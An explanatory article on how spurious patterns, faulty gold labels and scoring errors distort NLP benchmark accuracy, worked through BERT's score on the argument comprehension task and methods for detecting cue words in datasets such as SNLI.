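# Spurious patterns in NLP benchmarks, and how to check an accuracy score by reading the errors

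## What an accuracy score counts, and what it leaves out

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers. Researchers run a language model on the items and report its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that match the recorded ones. Accuracy lets researchers compare models that have little else in common, and people usually take a high score as evidence that a model has the skill named in the benchmark's title.

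An accuracy score can overstate or understate a model's skill. It can overstate skill when the test items contain spurious patterns, which are surface features, such as the word "not", that go with particular answers in the dataset but aren't part of the skill being tested. In 2019, the language model BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, but its accuracy fell to chance when Niven and Kao balanced these patterns across the answers. The score can understate skill when a recorded answer is wrong, or when the program that compares answers rejects a correct one.

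### How a benchmark is made

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric used together to measure some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which credits only answers identical to the recorded ones. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so how useful the score is depends on how well the task represents it.

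In natural language inference, a widely used task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if the premise makes it definitely false, and neutral if the hypothesis might be true. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", the correct label is entailment.

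That pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They used photograph captions as premises and paid about 2,500 online workers to write three hypotheses per caption, one for each label. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers then each chose a label. If at least three of the five people (the hypothesis writer and these four) picked the same label, it became the gold label, which the benchmark counts as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and no label got three votes on about 2%.

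A gold label of this sort is the result of a vote, sometimes a close one. One caption reads "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding it. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The gold label is therefore neutral, and a model's score counts this item the same as a unanimous one. For this reason, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, warn against confusing gold labels with truth. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that labels stay fixed after release and pass into later benchmarks, including any errors. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing ones.

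Bowman and colleagues split their 570,152 pairs into a training set of 550,152, a development set of 10,000 for checking progress, and a test set of 10,000 for the final score. Each photo caption appears in only one of the three sets, so a model can't raise its test score by memorizing captions from training.

The other common form is multiple choice. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses terms from school testing, in which the question is called the stem, one choice is right, and the other choices are called distractors. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from the written test for Ukrainian appeal judges. The stem is about which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right choice is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "Perform various everyday transactions".

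### Accuracy and its baselines

Accuracy is the fraction of items on which the model's prediction matches the gold label. When the two differ, the item is a mismatch, whether the error is in the prediction or the label. A model that scores 77% on 100 items has 23 mismatches.

Whether 77% is good depends on what a model could score with no skill. The usual baseline is chance, which *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) defines as the expected accuracy of guessing labels uniformly at random. That is 50% with two options, 33.3% with three, and 25% with four. Labels are seldom spread quite evenly, so a second baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent one. On the Ukrainian test, the right choice is in position A on 28.9% of items, so a program that always answers A beats chance by almost four points. A program that picks the choice with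 the most words scores 30.1%.

The best score from random guessing also tends to rise with the number of attempts. Researchers commonly test several wordings of a prompt on the same small dataset and keep the best result. Yauney and Mimno argue that this result should be compared with the best of an equal number of random guessers. In their experiments on 16 tasks, more than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance did not beat this stricter baseline.

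A human baseline is supposed to show what people who have the skill would score. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included one, and the human score can be less reliable than the model's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the human scores were produced for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, on six of which the best systems had outscored people. For six of the ten tasks, SuperGLUE's creators had paid crowdworkers to label 100 random test items and had taken the majority vote of five. The systems were scored on the whole test set, and on one task those 100 items made up 3% of it.

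Declerck and colleagues also argue that a system can answer correctly without real evidence by using spurious correlations between training and test items, which the people it competes with cannot do. A model may therefore beat the human baseline by using these correlations rather than by doing the task better than people.

### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network of the same name, trained to fill in words masked out of books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a benchmark's training set, adjusting its weights so that its predictions fit the gold labels.

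Researchers now mostly prompt a model instead, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes the two main ways to do this. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes some worked examples.

A model fine-tuned on SNLI can learn from half a million pairs that negation tends to go with contradiction, while a prompted model is given a few dozen examples at most. Brown and colleagues therefore expected zero-shot prompting to avoid spurious correlations, except those that occur very broadly across the pretraining text. This exception matters in practice, because Ovcharov found in August 2026 that some current models still beat chance on the Ukrainian test with the question hidden, although nobody had fine-tuned them on it.

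### Where spurious patterns come from

People who are paid to write many test items develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several of these habits in SNLI. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock. In the neutral sentence, the woman sells her sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

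The worker made the caption vaguer to write something certainly true, added a purpose to write something that might be true, and added "not" to write something false. Other workers did the same with other captions. Some wrote false sentences using "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also common in false sentences, apparently because many of the photographs showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. A cue is a single feature that goes with one label, such as "not" or "sleeping".

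The instructions to workers probably helped create these patterns. They gave the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with three example answers: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" became typical of neutral sentences.

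This pattern doesn't make any individual item wrong. For example, the sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict the caption. The problem is that negation appears too often under one label across the dataset.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem when distractors can be ruled out without reading the question. Ovcharov notes that writers work under time pressure and have to make each distractor wrong for some reason, so they name the wrong authority, misstate a deadline or include a claim found in no statute. In the question about children under 14, "various everyday transactions" is not a phrase in Ukrainian law, so someone who knows the civil code could cross out that option before reading the question. Ovcharov found no such leak in a law benchmark whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the stem and can't be judged without them.

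An invented example shows how much one cue can raise accuracy. In a set of 300 inference items, 100 per label, half of the contradiction hypotheses contain a negation, but only a tenth of the other hypotheses do. A program that reads only the hypothesis answers "contradiction" when it finds a negation and "entailment" otherwise. It gets 50 contradictions, 90 entailments and no neutral items right, which is 140 of 300, or 46.7%, against a chance level of 33.3%. Individual cue words in real datasets are much rarer than this, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, but there are many of them and a trained model can combine them.

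The test set would not catch such a program, because its items come from the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, as the training items. Keeping the training and test captions separate does not change this. If negation marks contradictions in the training set, it marks them about as often in the test set, so the rule scores about as well there. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) conclude more generally in *Beyond Leaderboards* that test data from the same distribution as the training data cannot reveal this fault. (Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model has seen the test items themselves in training and may simply remember the answers.) In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Heinzerling proposed that until someone has checked a new dataset for cues, researchers should claim performance only on the dataset,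 not on the task.

### Four cases behind one score

Suppose a model labels the sentence about the woman and her sticks a contradiction. It may have inferred that someone selling sticks takes money for them, or it may have responded to the word "not". The prediction counts as correct either way, even if the model relied on that cue instead of the intended reasoning.

The line between a shortcut and a real ability is not always sharp. Balepur and colleagues discuss an item whose choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might reason that the other three do not degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer the question it inferred. The second route uses much of the knowledge the item was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice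 Test-Takers* (2025) likewise treats success without the question as sometimes a flaw and sometimes a real ability.

Mismatches between a model's answer and the gold label are also of two kinds, because either the answer or the label can be wrong. If a model reads that a woman is talking to two men on a loading dock and denies that at least three people are there, its answer is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item about 28 cookies in "14 bags with equal number of cookies". The question is how many bags of cookies there are, but the gold label is 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

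The scoring rule can also reject correct answers, even when the gold label is sound. Exact match is the most common metric in the review by Bean and colleagues, where 81.3% of benchmarks use it at least partly. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, it rejected "the entire limb" because the gold label was "entire_limb". Programming benchmarks instead run automated tests on the model's code, and these tests can also be faulty. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of the problems in an audited subset had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The subset consisted of problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark may well be lower.

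A scoring error can look like a scientific finding. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a run in which a model appeared to answer 154 of 400 questions correctly without a hint and none of 400 with a misleading hint, which suggested that the hint had a large effect. When the researchers read the responses, they found that every one marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the scoring program had failed to remove it. With the markers removed, all 800 responses were correct.

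Accuracy counts the answers that match the labels, whatever the reason for each match or mismatch. A score of 80% on 100 items might consist of 78 answers the model reached by skill and 2 it reached through spurious cues, or of 50 by skill and 30 through cues. The 20 mismatches might all be model failures, or they might be 5 failures and 15 bad labels.

Bad labels matter more as models improve. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong and a model answers those items correctly, those items make up an eighth of its mismatches when it scores 60%, and five-sixths when it scores 94%. Vendrow and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the items in GSM8K are faulty. In most of the fifteen older benchmarks they examined, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

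A wrong gold label can also raise a model's score. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model trained to grade other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Those agreements count as correct answers, though the skill being tested is very unlikely to have produced them.

To interpret an accuracy score, researchers therefore need to check why the model got its right answers and whether the answers marked wrong are really wrong. A correct label looks the same whether skill or a cue produced it, so researchers have to change the items and see what happens to the predictions. When a prediction doesn't match the gold label, someone can read the item and judge between the two.

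## A worked case: BERT and the argument comprehension task

BERT scored 77% on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a benchmark in which a system has to find the unstated assumption behind an argument. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, reported this score and then argued that everyone should disregard it. They counted cue words in the dataset, trained BERT on incomplete arguments, and rebuilt the test so that the cue words could no longer help. Their main finding has held up, but part of their argument for it is weaker than they made it sound, and a later correction changes what one of the experiments shows.

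### Claims, reasons and warrants

People leave assumptions out when they argue. Someone who tells you to take an umbrella because it is raining doesn't add that getting wet is bad. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of connecting assumption a warrant. Each ARCT item contains a claim, a reason for the claim, and two candidate warrants. The correct warrant makes the reason support the claim, while the other, called the alternative warrant, makes the same reason support the opposite claim.

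In Niven and Kao's example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which means that people who dislike Google can use another search engine. The alternative warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google", which would leave people no real choice and make Google a harmful monopoly. (In The Gradient, Heinzerling called the example unfortunate, because "redirect" here has to mean something like showing Google's results.) To choose correctly, a system needs to know two things that the item doesn't state: that Google is a search engine, and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

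Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues built the dataset for *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2018) from readers' comments on 188 debates on the New York Times website. Crowdworkers first picked out the reasons in the comments. They then wrote the alternative warrant, which had to explain how the reason could support the opposite claim. They wrote the correct warrant last, by changing the alternative as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. One commenter wanted a ban on declawing cats because cats need their claws for defense. The alternative warrant was "most house cats don't face enemies", and the correct one was "most house cats face enemies".

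In the cat example, the edit removed a negation. More often, the alternative warrant was a plain assertion that was easy to reverse by adding "not", so correct warrants contained "not" more often than wrong ones. This annotation artifact arose even though the procedure was careful. The small edits kept the two options close in wording, which should have made the choice harder.

Habernal and colleagues split the 1,970 items in the finished dataset by the year of the debate, with 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. They also gave 173 people ten items each, drawn from a pool of 100 test items. The average score across all 173 was 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. Niven and Kao call 79.8% the score of untrained people, but that average includes the trained ones.

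### A score close to the human average

In a 2018 competition on ARCT, only three of the 21 systems beat the random baseline by a statistically significant margin. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reported 71.2% accuracy for the winner, GIST, and 60.6% for the runner-up.

Niven and Kao then fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the same data 20 times, each time with a different random seed. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the training items. The best run scored 77.0%, less than three points below the human average.

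BERT's 77% was the highest test score from 20 runs. The median was 71.2%, level with GIST. In five of the runs, BERT failed to train and scored close to chance, as it sometimes does on small datasets. The other 15 averaged 71.6%.

Even so, Niven and Kao thought it was too high. Nothing in the training data could have taught BERT about search engines and monopolies, so they did not see how it could be following the arguments. To find out what it was doing, they looked at the items that BERT classified easily in run after run. These items suggested that BERT was relying on cue words in the warrants, above all "not".

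Habernal and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about the competition systems. All 21 systems had answered the same 32 test items correctly, and the correct warrant in these items contained a negation. In one of them, the argument was that Turkey doesn't belong in NATO because it has little in common with the other members. The correct warrant was "diversity wouldn't be good for NATO", and the alternative was the same sentence with "would".

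Every system had failed on another 13 items, in which the negation was in the wrong warrant. One of them reuses the Google claim and reason with different warrants. The correct warrant is that people can opt out of Google's search index, and the wrong one is that they cannot. A system that has learned to pick the warrant with "not" gets this item wrong and the item about redirecting right.

Habernal and colleagues had not uncovered any of this when they read 50 random mistakes by their own best system for the paper introducing the task. They found no pattern, which isn't surprising. When a cue helps more often than it hurts, most of its effects are in the correct answers, and the mistakes it causes are mixed in with mistakes that have other causes. The 13 items that every system missed were more informative because so many failures on one item suggest a shared cause. Suspicion about BERT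 arose from its success on the task rather than from its errors.

### What one word is worth

A cue can be reliable but rare, or common but barely better than chance. Niven and Kao defined three quantities to separate these cases. Let n be the number of items and k the cue.

- Applicability, α(k), is the number of items in which k occurs in one of the two warrants but not in the other.
- Productivity, π(k), is the number of those items in which the warrant containing k is the correct one, divided by α(k).
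- Coverage, ξ(k), is α(k)/n, the share of all items to which the cue applies.

The item about redirecting counts toward the applicability of "not", because only one of its warrants contains the word (Niven and Kao write out "don't" as "do not" in a later version of the example). It also counts toward productivity, because that warrant is correct. If both warrants contained "not", the word couldn't help anyone choose between them, and the item would count toward neither measure. With two options, a cue is useful when its productivity is above 0.5.

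A very simple program could pick the warrant with "not" wherever the cue applies and guess everywhere else. Its expected accuracy would be ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are Niven and Kao's, and the last comes from this formula.

| Items | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of picking "not", otherwise guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
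| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

Across the whole dataset, the program scores 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57.0%. On the test set, where BERT scored 77%, the program scores only 51.5%, about seven items out of 444 more than guessing would get right. For "not" alone to produce 77% there, its productivity would have to be 0.85 instead of 0.52.

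So "not" can't explain the result by itself, and popular retellings in which BERT simply looked for that word are wrong. Niven and Kao themselves found other useful cues, including "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot", though the single words were less productive overall. They also found that BERT's easy items depended less on "not" than those of two simpler networks, and concluded that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and use something else.

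They did not identify what that something else was. Their counts cover only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and a network with BERT's capacity can use combinations that these counts would miss. The counts show that ARCT contained cues and that its training set rewarded using them, but they leave most of the gap between 51.5% and 77% unexplained.

### Hiding the claim and the reason

Niven and Kao next ran a partial-input test, which did not require them to name the cues. In this kind of test, researchers remove a part of each item that the task requires and see how well a model does without it. Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the two warrants alone, on the warrants with the reason, and on the warrants with the claim. In each case, BERT lacked a complete argument to match with a warrant.

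| What BERT received | Mean | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

In the second row, BERT was given only the warrants, and it still chose the correct one 71.2% of the time in its best run. Its median was less than four points below its median on complete items. The two simpler networks did about as well on warrants alone as on complete items.

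Niven and Kao tried to account for all of BERT's 77% accuracy. With only the warrants, BERT scored 71.2%. Adding the reason gained 3.8 points and adding the claim gained 2.0, for a total of 77.0%. They concluded from this that spurious cues could account for "the entirety" of BERT's performance.

The sum proves very little, because it assumes that BERT's gain from the reason and its gain from the claim add up, and they may not. The two gains could overlap. The claim and the reason together could also improve accuracy in a way that neither does alone, as one would expect if BERT were following the argument.

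It also relies on the best runs. If we use medians instead, adding the reason to the warrants lowers accuracy by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2. The same sum then predicts 40.2% for complete items, but the true median is 71.2%. The drops probably occurred because many of these runs failed to train, as five of the runs on complete items had, and not because more information made the task harder. With the claim and the warrants, at least half of the runs scored 50.3% or less.

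The best score from several runs also partly reflects luck. On 444 items, a score near 77% has a standard error of about two points, which is as large as the gain that Niven and Kao attribute to the claim. In the notes that accompany their code, they report repeating the experiments after fixing a bug in how the program set its random seeds. The best score of the smaller version of BERT rose from 68.5% to 72.5%, a bigger change than the 3.8 points they had attributed to the reason. For the larger version, the best score was 77.5% and the median was 69.0%.

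A more basic problem, which better statistics would not solve, is that the networks that saw only warrants were different from the one that scored 77%. Their success shows that the warrants contain enough information to reach 71% without comprehension, but not that a network given the whole argument used only that information. Researchers disagree about how much partial-input tests can establish in general. To learn what BERT did with complete arguments, Niven and Kao needed to test it on complete arguments where the cues would not help.

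### Negating the claim

Habernal and colleagues had built ARCT in a way that made this fairly easy. The alternative warrant makes the reason support the opposite claim, so negating the claim creates a new item in which the previously wrong answer is right.

In the altered copy of the Google item, the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", and the reason is still that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao made such a copy of every test item and kept the originals, for a total of 888 items. The dataset already contained the opposite of most claims, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

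A program that looks for "not" gets the original Google item right and the copy wrong. Any rule that uses only the warrants, however complicated, also gets exactly one of the two right, because both items have the same warrants and the rule picks the same one each time. Every cue in the warrants therefore has a productivity of exactly 0.5. Adding the reason makes no difference, because it is also the same in both items.

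Niven and Kao called the result an adversarial dataset. Heinzerling objected that "adversarial" usually describes items that mislead a model, whereas these items only make the cues uninformative. "Balanced" is the better word. A set balanced this way is one kind of challenge set, a collection of test items on which a suspected cue carries no information or points to the wrong answer.

On the balanced set, BERT's best run scored 53.3%, and its median score was 50.5%. With the claim hidden, no run scored above 50.2%, a result that the way the set was built nearly guarantees. In the reruns with the corrected seeds, the best score on complete items was 53.9%.

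Niven and Kao first wrote that BERT had also trained on balanced items. In a later correction, they explained that the training items had kept their original claims, and that they had enlarged the training set only by adding copies with swapped warrants. Habernal and colleagues had also doubled their training data by swapping, which meant reversing the order of the two warrants and changing the label to match. If Niven and Kao did the same, BERT could learn nothing new from the copies about which wording tends to be correct, because it scored each warrant separately, regardless of order.

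On that reading, the networks that scored about 50% had trained on essentially the same data as the network that scored 77%. This makes the experiment a better test of the 77% score, because it shows how well BERT performs after training on ARCT when the cues in the warrants cancel out. It also means the experiment can't show that BERT is unable to learn the task from balanced items, because BERT never trained on any.

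Niven and Kao had a reason to keep the original claims in training. They acknowledge in the correction that negating the claims removes cues in the warrants but leaves cues that link a claim to a warrant. For example, a program could pick the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant otherwise. It would get both Google items right without understanding either. A network trained on negated claims could learn such rules, and the balanced test set would not expose them.

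The balanced set allows a rough estimate of how much BERT understood. Suppose it understood a share c of the arguments and got both copies of those right. Suppose also that on the rest it picked the same warrant whatever the claim was, and so got one copy right. Its accuracy would then be c + (1 − c)/2. On these assumptions, the median score of 50.5% implies that BERT understood about 1% of the arguments, and the best run implies just under 7%, some of which will be luck. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". "Almost nothing" would be safer, but the balanced set supports their conclusion far better than their sum of best runs does.

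The estimate assumes that a model that fails a negated item didn't understand the original argument. But a model might follow the original and fail the negated copy because it overlooked the change from "is not" to "is" in the claim. That would also be a failure of comprehension, though a narrower one than Niven and Kao describe.

Some of the copies may also be poor arguments. Habernal and colleagues had workers rate how logical each alternative warrant was from 0 to 2, and kept those averaging at least 0.68. An alternative warrant near that threshold was good enough as a wrong answer, but in the negated copy it has to be the right one. The human scores of 79.8% and 90.9% come only from original items, so they don't measure how well people would do on the copies.

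### Later scores on the balanced set

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested nine models on ARCT without fine-tuning. For each item, they made two sentences, each joining the reason, one of the two warrants and the claim. The model's answer was whichever sentence it rated as more probable, averaged over the words. The larger BERT scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the balanced set. The best model, the larger version of RoBERTa, scored 54.3% and 59.9%. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on much more text.

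All nine models did slightly better on the balanced set than on the original one. This fits Niven and Kao's account. A model that has never trained on ARCT has had no chance to learn that the correct warrants tend to contain "not", so removing that pattern doesn't lower its accuracy.

Two years later, fine-tuned models scored far above chance on the balanced set. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) trained several models on 2,420 items that included negated claims and tested them on the 888 balanced items. RoBERTa averaged 81.5% over five runs. Habernal and colleagues had tried training on negated claims in 2018, but their much simpler networks learned nothing from them.

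| Model | Training on ARCT | Accuracy on the balanced set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | Original claims | 50.4% | Niven and Kao |
| BERT (large) | None | 51.7% | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoBERTa (large) | None | 59.9% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (medium) | Original and negated claims | 54.0% | Branco and colleagues |
| T5 (large) | Original and negated claims | 74.3% | Branco and colleagues |
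| RoBERTa (large) | Original and negated claims | 81.5% | Branco and colleagues |

Branco and colleagues did not take the last row as evidence of the comprehension that BERT lacked, because they had also run partial-input tests. RoBERTa did almost as well without the reason, which is half of the argument, scoring 78.5% compared with 83.1% on complete items. When they hid the claim instead, it fell to 50.0%, as it had to.

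Branco and colleagues then used Niven and Kao's measures to look for the cues responsible, and found none. The most common words and word pairs, including "not", all had a productivity of 0.5. The test items also did not overlap with the text RoBERTa was originally trained on, so it was unlikely to have memorized the answers. They suspected more complicated shortcuts that their methods could not detect. In another test, they used a program to replace words with close substitutes, searching for changes that would alter the model's answer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 35.5 points, to below chance.

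At least some of the 78.5% that RoBERTa scored without the reason may come from knowledge of the topic rather than spurious patterns. Someone who reads only that Google is a harmful monopoly, and then has to choose between "all other search engines redirect to Google" and its opposite, will probably choose correctly by using what they know about monopolies. They are still not doing the task that Habernal and colleagues designed, which was to connect a particular reason to a claim. Neither the score nor the word counts can distinguish this use of knowledge from reliance on spurious patterns.

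The 2021 scores appear to be the latest published for the balanced set. There seem to be none for GPT-4 or any later large language model, so BERT's failure on these items doesn't show how current models would do. Anyone who produces a new score would have to check for contamination, since the items and their answers have been online for years.

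## Looking for cues in the dataset

Niven and Kao came to suspect that the word "not" was a cue by looking at the items that were easy for BERT. Researchers can also start from the dataset, before they choose a model to evaluate. They need only the items, the gold labels and at most a simple classifier, and they may find cues that nobody suspected. They need other experiments to find out whether a particular language model uses those cues.

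### Counting words

The simplest check is to count how often each word occurs under each label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In the invented set of 300 inference items described earlier, 70 hypotheses contain a negation, and 50 of these are contradictions. If negation were unrelated to the label, about 23 of the 70 would be contradictions. The actual count is 2.14 times as high, and the PMI is the logarithm of that ratio.

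This measure overrates rare words. If "zeppelin" occurs once in the dataset, in a contradiction, its ratio is 3 and it ranks above negation, although a single occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues solved this by adding 100 to every count, which makes a word that occurs once look almost evenly spread across the labels. This works, but the choice of 100 is arbitrary.

A hypothesis's length and its word overlap with the caption can also be cues. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers often wrote an entailment by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis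 with complete overlap is an entailment about 96% of the time, but only about 3% of all hypotheses have it.

### Ruling out chance

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the arbitrary adjustment for rare words with a standard significance test:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word and the label were unrelated (1/2 for two equally common labels, 1/3 for three). The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in p, so a z of 3 means p is three such fluctuations above p₀.

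We can apply this to "not" in the argument task (ARCT), using Niven and Kao's applicability as n and their productivity as p. "Not" applies to 66% of the 1,210 training items, so n is about 799. Its productivity is 0.65, so z is 0.15 / √(0.25/799), or about 8.5.

| Split | Items | n for "not" | p | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,210 | 799 | 0.65 | 8.5 |
| Development | 316 | 139 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
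| Test | 444 | 342 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the training figure. In the test split, though, a fair coin would favor "not" at least this much about 23% of the time, so the association isn't significant. The test split is large enough to detect an association as strong as the one in training, since a productivity of 0.65 would have given a z of about 5.5. The association really is weaker there, perhaps because Habernal and colleagues took the three splits from debates in different years. An audit for fine-tuned models has to include the training set, because checking only the test items would have missed the strongest single-word cue in the training data.

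A researcher who tests every word in a dataset also has to allow for words that pass by chance. SNLI contains about 28,000 distinct words, so at a significance level of 0.01, about 280 would pass the test for a given label even if none had a real association with it. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28,000 tests, this raises the z a word needs to pass from about 2.3 to about 5.

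"Not" easily passes this stricter test in ARCT's training data. Its value of 2.8 in the development split would be high enough if "not" were the only word tested, but a search through even 100 words requires about 3.7. It is sensible to search one part of the data and then test the few best candidates on another part, since testing so few words requires little correction. "Not" also passes this way, because it stands out in the training items and holds up in the development items.

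The test flags many more words in SNLI than a PMI ranking does. The two words with the highest z for neutral hypotheses are "to" and "for", which both appear in the purpose clause "to help provide for her family". They are too common to stand out by PMI, which doesn't account for how much evidence supports a small deviation.

The test has the opposite weakness, because with enough data it flags deviations too small to matter. If a word occurred 100,000 times in a dataset with three labels, the corrected test would flag it if 34.1% of its occurrences were under one label instead of 33.3%. Such an association is real but almost useless for guessing answers. Researchers should report p and n along with z, so that readers can see how well a cue predicts the label.

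Gardner and colleagues used a simple model to explain why large datasets have so many of these associations. Suppose a writer thinks of a word equally often under two labels but discards a fraction r of the items that combine it with the second label. For every item kept under the first label, 1 − r remain under the second, so the first label's share is 1/(2 − r). If r is only 0.1, this share is 52.6%, and the word needs about 9,000 occurrences to reach a z of 5. By the same formula, the 0.65 for "not" in ARCT corresponds to discarding 46% of the items in which "not" was in the wrong warrant. Collecting more items in the same way makes the deviation easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

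### Hiding part of the item

Counting finds only the cues that someone has thought to count. A partial-input test uses a classifier to search for cues instead, as when Niven and Kao gave BERT only the warrants.

The hidden part should be necessary for the task. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) argued in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that inference should depend on both sentences, so they hid the premise. In a multiple-choice test, the natural part to hide is the question. Sometimes hiding a part removes very little information. One dataset in their study pairs the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with a hypothesis that replaces "they" with "dogs". The hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, and anyone who knows about dogs can judge it without seeing the premise.

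The choice of classifier determines what a good score means. A simple classifier trained on the partial items can find regularities specific to the dataset, and if it only counts words, it is very unlikely to have succeeded by reasoning. A large language model that receives the partial items in a prompt, with no training on them, relies on what it learned in earlier training. It may miss regularities in the dataset, and it may also answer correctly from legitimate knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning a large model on the partial items lets it use both the dataset's regularities and its earlier training, so the test is more powerful but the result is harder to interpret.

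The score also has to be compared with the right baseline, which is usually the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. The baseline must come from the same split as the score. On SciTail, a dataset of science sentences, Poliak and colleagues' classifier scored 66.6% on both the development and test sets. The most frequent label made up 50.4% of the development set and 60.0% of the test set, so the classifier beat the baseline by about 16 points on the development set and under 7 on the test set.

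### Results from 2018

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, using fastText, an off-the-shelf model that uses counts of words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most frequent label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% on genres from the training set and 52.3% on new genres, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most frequent label.

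Poliak and colleagues ran a small neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. In the table, the MultiNLI scores for this network and for always guessing the most frequent label come from the development set, because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label | Best result on full items at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
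| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | People labeled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
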